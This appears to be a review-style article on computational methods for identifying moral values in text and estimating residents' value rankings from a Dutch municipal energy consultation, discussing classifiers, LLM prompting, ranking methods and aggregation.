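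Newer evidence suggests that Park and colleagues were too general in concluding that self-supervision alone is not enough to capture several distinct moral values. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, such as care or loyalty, they averaged a model's internal activity on short scenarios about that foundation and subtracted its average activity on other scenarios. This gave a direction inside the model for each foundation. The directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with different foundations, and they were already present in models trained only to predict text. Pushing a model's activity along a direction changed its moral answers in predictable ways.

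Large models seem to learn the distinctions from text alone, but researchers need labels to locate and check them. Yu and colleagues, for example, needed scenarios with human labels to find the directions. The 2024 result still holds for the much smaller model and the training method that Park and her co-authors used.

### Labelling with large language models

Researchers can now also describe the values in a prompt and ask a language model to label the text. In 2024, this was not clearly better than training a classifier. *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2024) compared a version of GPT-3 with classifiers trained on Reddit comments and found that the classifiers worked very well across subjects.

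Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, got better results from prompting by having the model consider all the values at once instead of answering a separate question about each. On Reddit comments, this raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity (another name for purity). Values often occur together, so knowing that a comment is about loyalty helps a model decide whether it is also about authority.

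A classifier trained on the three large collections of tweets, news and Reddit comments still did best on texts from those collections, but prompting usually did better on new domains. The team compared prompting GPT-4o-mini, without further training, with two trained models on five foundations in each of four new datasets. Prompting gave the best result in 12 of the 20 cases. One of the trained models was GPT-4o-mini itself, trained further on 30,000 labelled examples. Most of the test sets had been public for years, so some of them may have been in GPT-4o-mini's original training data. However, current models are well ahead of GPT-4o-mini and would probably do better.

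Someone starting today should therefore try a prompt before collecting thousands of labels. Liscio's view of the older approach has changed too. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, cites the 2022 study as evidence that transferring a classifier between domains has "limited efficacy" for predicting values. However, the trade-off the 2022 study found still exists. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on only 50 or 300 examples, it often got worse on new domains. The lesson about micro F1 also applies to large language models.

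### When annotators disagree

Better models don't help if people disagree about the right answer. Dobrinoiu and colleagues asked five computer science students to label 50 motivations from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân with an adapted version of Schwartz's list. Their agreement on the values was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.0144. Agreement on Schwartz's values was also low in the Axies study, but not this low. With so little agreement, a majority label depends more on who was in the group than on the text.

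The team therefore tried to predict each annotator's labels separately. They gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, that annotator's judgments of the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the same text and of similar ones. The average F1 rose from 0.217 without this information to about 0.35 with all four kinds of judgment and ten examples. Examples of only one kind of judgment did not improve on the baseline. The best score, 0.444, was for the annotator who knew most about value theory.

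The improvement appeared for all five people, which is encouraging in such a small study. But the prompt included the person's judgments about the same text whose values the model had to predict. If Amber has to label the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of a motivation before the model can predict its value, it would be easier to ask her which value she sees in it. The method would be more useful if her judgments about other texts were enough.

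### Keeping moral language in news summaries

Liscio has also used value classification to improve AI-written news summaries. If an article quotes campaigners who condemn a climate plan in strong moral terms, a summary may say only that they criticized it. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, tried to prevent this by telling a language model which morally loaded words to preserve. They used 400 news articles in which people had marked such words, and kept 60 articles for testing.

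The team compared five prompts. One asked for an ordinary summary, and another asked the model to preserve the moral framing. The other three also listed words to keep, which came from the summarizing model, from human annotators, or from a smaller model trained on the human annotations. The trained model found the moral words much better than three larger prompted models, with an F1 of 47.2 against 22 to 24. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that training still helps when the new texts resemble the old ones.

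Crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well the summaries preserved passages they had marked as moral. Summaries based on the trained model's list averaged 3.40 and ordinary summaries 3.15, a small but statistically significant difference. Eight media and communication experts judged 24 of the articles and saw a larger gap, 3.96 against 2.83. The automated measures of summary quality hardly changed.

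Summaries made with the human lists preserved more of the moral words than those made with the trained model's lists, but crowd workers did not rate them higher, and the number of preserved words did not correlate with the ratings. Some summaries also made neutral passages sound moral, attributing to the journalist a judgment the journalist never made. This error accounted for 23% of the experts' comments on summaries for which the language model had chosen its own words, and 2% of their comments on summaries that used the trained model's list.

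## Can an AI tell which values a person puts first?

Once a program has found the values in a resident's motivations, it still has to rank them. Choices alone often don't show the order, as with Amber's points for local power generation. Someone who installs solar panels may care most about sustainability or about saving money. A council that knows which can better predict whether this person would support a more expensive green policy.

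Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, therefore combined people's choices with the reasons they wrote down. When the two conflicted, the team gave priority to the reasons. They based this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that people who value something treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. In the paper's example, Alice values online privacy but may still post a photo of her conference talk, because recognition matters more to her in that case. But if she never considers privacy when deciding what to share, she probably doesn't value it.

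The methods also rely on the stronger assumption that people mention the values behind a choice when they explain it. Alice could think about privacy but leave it out of a two-line answer.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) extended the work with a way to decide which participants to ask for clarification. This version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

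### The energy consultation

Both papers use the PVE in Súdwest-Fryslân, where 1,376 residents each had 100 points to divide among six policy options. Policy makers had developed the options with a panel of 45 citizens. The most popular options were for the municipality to take the lead, with 29 points on average, and for residents to organize things themselves, with 22. Of the participants, 876 explained at least one of their choices, writing 3,229 motivations in total.

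Four annotators read the motivations and agreed on a list of 18 values. They worked from residents' own words, as Axies does, but didn't use Axies. For the experiments, the team kept five values that appeared at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. Leadership here means that someone clearly takes charge of the energy transition.

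The short list keeps the demonstration simple, and the methods also work with longer ones. But it leaves out concerns that many residents raised, such as a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, which the annotators marked 185 times. Energy independence isn't among the original 18 values either. If Amber worries most about imported gas, the program would rank five values for her without including the one she cares about most.

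### From points to a ranking

The methods link options to values with a value-option matrix, a table with a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it isn't. Every resident starts with the same matrix, which has a 1 wherever at least 20 motivations for an option, across all participants, mention the value.

Method C uses choices alone. It scores each value by adding up the points a resident gave to the options with a 1 for that value. In the paper's example, a resident divides the points as 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20.

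| | 1: Municipality leads | 2: Residents do it | 3: Market decides | 4: A few large sites | 5: Storage | 6: Major supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points given** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
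| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness comes first, followed by cooperation, nature, leadership and self-determination.

Method MC corrects the matrix when a motivation conflicts with this ranking. Suppose the resident justifies option 3 by leadership alone. Three values rank above leadership, but the resident didn't mention them, so MC treats them as irrelevant to this choice and sets their entries for option 3 to 0. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose 30 points, while nature's entry was already 0. In the order of the table, the scores are now 70, 70, 60, 50 and 30. Cost-effectiveness ties with nature, leadership moves up to third, and cooperation drops from second to fourth.

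Leadership moves up only because cooperation loses points. MC never changes a 0 to a 1, so cooperation gains nothing when a resident defends storage as a way of working together. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that does add the 1, which seems more faithful to the idea that reasons come first. The pseudocode for MC in the two estimation papers also doesn't check that the resident left out the higher-ranked value, so if followed literally, it would remove cost-effectiveness from an option that someone justified by both cost and leadership.

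Method MO deals with conflicting motivations. If the resident justifies option 1 by leadership and option 2 by self-determination, the resident seems to put a different value first each time. MO assumes that each reason applies only to the option it was given for, so self-determination loses the 10 points from option 1 and leadership loses the 20 from option 2.

Method TB uses motivations only to break ties, ranking a value the resident mentioned above one they never mentioned. Method M counts how often each value appears in the resident's motivations, without using the points or the matrix. The combined method runs MO, then MC, then TB.

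### How closely the rankings match human judgment

Two raters who knew the consultation read residents' choices and motivations, then judged which of two values a resident put first, or whether the two were equal. They made 1,047 judgments, of which 766 remained after the team removed the "I do not know" answers. Both raters had judged 269 of the same comparisons, and they agreed on 122 of them (45%), with a kappa of 0.247.

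On those 122 comparisons, the combined method matched the raters 2.64 times as often as choices alone. Motivations alone and MC did nearly as well, while MO did slightly worse than choices alone. The 2022 paper had reported a factor of 3.31. Its matrix gave cooperation a 1 for option 4, although only 17 motivations for that option mentioned cooperation. The later paper corrected this, which may explain part of the drop.

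Choices alone are a weak baseline here, because method C ranks cost-effectiveness first for everyone. Each option has at least 58 motivations that mention cost, so cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column and always receives all of a resident's points. Other values can tie with it but can't score higher. A resident who gave all 100 points to a few large sites, to keep turbines out of the rest of the landscape, would still appear to care about cost at least as much as about the landscape.

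The matrix also leaves out how often the annotators found each value. For option 1, 349 motivations mention leadership and 90 mention cost, yet both values get a 1. A matrix based on these frequencies would have been a fairer test of what choices can reveal. The raters saw only pairs of values drawn from rankings on which the methods disagreed, so the factor of 2.64 doesn't measure accuracy across all comparisons.

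The evaluation is good evidence that reading people's reasons helps, but much weaker evidence that adding their choices improves the results further. Liscio and colleagues say that this second point needs more data. It matters in practice because the two best methods would give the council different results. Averaged over residents, the method that uses only reasons ranks leadership first, while the combined method ranks cost-effectiveness and nature at the top, with leadership among the three values below them.

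### Asking the residents whose answers conflict

A resident's choices and motivations may conflict because the language model misread a motivation, or because people don't always act on their values. Asking the resident would help in either case, since they could correct the model or reconsider the choice. But few people want to answer follow-up questions, so the 2024 paper tests a form of active learning that starts with the residents whose choices and motivations conflict most.

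To measure inconsistency, the team compares the ranking from choices alone with the ranking from motivations alone, using the Kemeny distance:

*d* = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |*x*ⱼₖ − *y*ⱼₖ|

Here *x*ⱼₖ is 1 if value *j* is above value *k* in the first ranking, −1 if it is below, and 0 if they tie. *y*ⱼₖ is defined the same way for the second ranking. Each pair of values in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, and each pair that ties in only one ranking adds 1. With five values, the maximum distance is 20.

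The experiment was a simulation that used the existing human labels in place of residents' answers. A small Dutch language model started with labels from 10% of the participants. In each round, it predicted the values in the remaining motivations, and the program picked the 39 people with the largest distances. The model then received the correct labels for their motivations and trained again. The team compared this method with picking 39 people at random and with picking the motivations for which the model's predictions were least certain.

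All three strategies improved the model quickly, and none was significantly better than the others. With about 30% of the motivations labelled, each came close to the results of a model trained on all the available labels. Even that fully trained model had a micro F1 of only 0.64, and its mistakes changed residents' rankings by an average distance of 1.88, roughly one reversed pair out of ten.

Liscio and colleagues suggest that large distances may not be very informative in this consultation, since the average resident already had a distance of 8. The strategy also tended to pick people who had written little, which gave the model less text to learn from in each round. Someone with one short motivation mentions few values, so most of their values tie, and that ranking differs greatly from the one based on points. Method C's fixed preference for cost-effectiveness probably made this worse,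 because a resident who never mentions cost looks inconsistent whatever they choose.

The result says little about whether asking people would help them reflect on their values, since nobody asked them anything.

### Are stated reasons good evidence?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments come mainly from intuition and people find reasons for them afterwards. A resident might dislike wind turbines on sight and then write that they waste money. An AI that gives priority to stated motivations would treat this rationalization as a value preference.

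Liscio and colleagues reply that they aren't trying to model how individuals reach moral decisions. They treat valuing as a process of deliberation that supports participation and makes it more legitimate. This is a reasonable defence for a consultation, where a council should respond to the arguments people offer. But it means the ranking describes the reasons residents are willing to give, which may differ from whatever made them choose. An AI agent that had to predict Amber's next decision would need to know what made her choose.

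The methods have more trouble with values that people don't mention, even if every reason they state is sincere. MC treats an unmentioned value as irrelevant to the option, but people also leave values out because they are in a hurry or think them obvious. The newer *Value Faces* (2026) handles this better. It has language models rate how strongly people express each of Schwartz's ten values in a conversation. The models must answer "no data" when a value doesn't come up, and may give the lowest rating only if the person actively rejects it. Across 12 models and 245 conversations, ratings from pairs of models differed by an average of 0.84 on a five-point scale. The models therefore agree fairly well with each other, though they could share the same mistakes.

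The raters in the energy study weren't the participants, so their agreement with a method doesn't show that the method found what residents value. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this and say the best solution would be to consult the participants. *AI and My Values* (2026) did so for a different system, in which a language model inferred people's values from casual chats. Participants compared the model's chart of their values with one based on their own questionnaire answers, without knowing which was which. They chose the questionnaire chart 75% of the time. The model did well on items that people found ambiguous in the questionnaire, but worse on values that had never come up in the chats.

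It is also unclear how long an estimate stays valid. The 2024 paper argues that value preferences tend to be stable, so knowing why residents support a solar subsidy would help with similar decisions later. This is hard to reconcile with the proposition in Liscio's thesis that people construct their preferences when they make a decision. Perhaps preferences are fairly stable within one context and change between contexts, which would fit the rest of his work. The paper allows for some change, suggesting that participants be able to revise their estimated rankings. But the data come from a single consultation, so they can't show whether the same residents would give the same reasons a year later.

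### Learning rankings from behaviour alone

Other researchers still try to learn value preferences from behaviour. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues give each value a weight and look for the weights that best explain what an agent does. They tested this on simulated agents, whose true weights they knew.

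In a firefighting simulation, the method recovered the weights almost exactly. In a second simulation, drivers chose routes across part of Shanghai's road network by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver gave these values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The method reproduced the driver's routes perfectly but estimated the weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It gave sustainability some weight because fast roads also tend to save fuel.

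This is the solar-panel problem again, and observing more of the same trips wouldn't solve it. The estimated weights still predicted about 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes, which would be good enough for a navigation app but would mislead a council that wanted to know whether drivers would accept a slower route to save fuel. The simulated drivers also followed their values without error, which real people don't. These results strongly support asking people why they made a choice, even if their answers are imperfect.

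### One ranking for the town

A council also needs to combine the individual rankings. Lera-Leri and colleagues did this for 795 participants in the energy consultation. If resident *i* puts value *j* in position *R*ᵢ[*j*], they look for the group positions *R*ₛ[*j*] that minimize

*U*ₚ = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ[*j*] − *R*ₛ[*j*]|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* sets the ethical principle. With *p* = 1, every unit of disagreement counts equally, which gives the utilitarian consensus. As *p* grows, large disagreements count for more, until only the largest one matters and the consensus is egalitarian.

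The utilitarian consensus ranks cost-effectiveness and nature joint first, with the other three values tied behind them. With *p* from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness moves slightly ahead of nature. Under the egalitarian principle, one resident at each extreme is enough to pull a value to the middle, so all five values tie in third position, which doesn't help the council set priorities. Compared with the utilitarian result, this reduces the largest gap between a resident and the group from 3 positions to 2 but raises the average gap by about 8%.

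The lead of cost-effectiveness is also somewhat doubtful, because the individual rankings come from the combined method, which starts with the matrix that favours cost-effectiveness. Aggregating the rankings can't remove a bias that affects them all in the same direction.

A single consensus can also hide groups that disagree. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) instead sort people into groups, each with its own value weights, and apply the method to real choices between train routes. They look for groups whose weights fit their members' choices well and differ clearly from those of other groups. In Súdwest-Fryslân, leadership, cooperation and self-determination all have an average position of about 2.9. Grouping the residents could show whether most are lukewarm about all three, or whether some want the municipality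 to take charge while others want it to stay out of the way.
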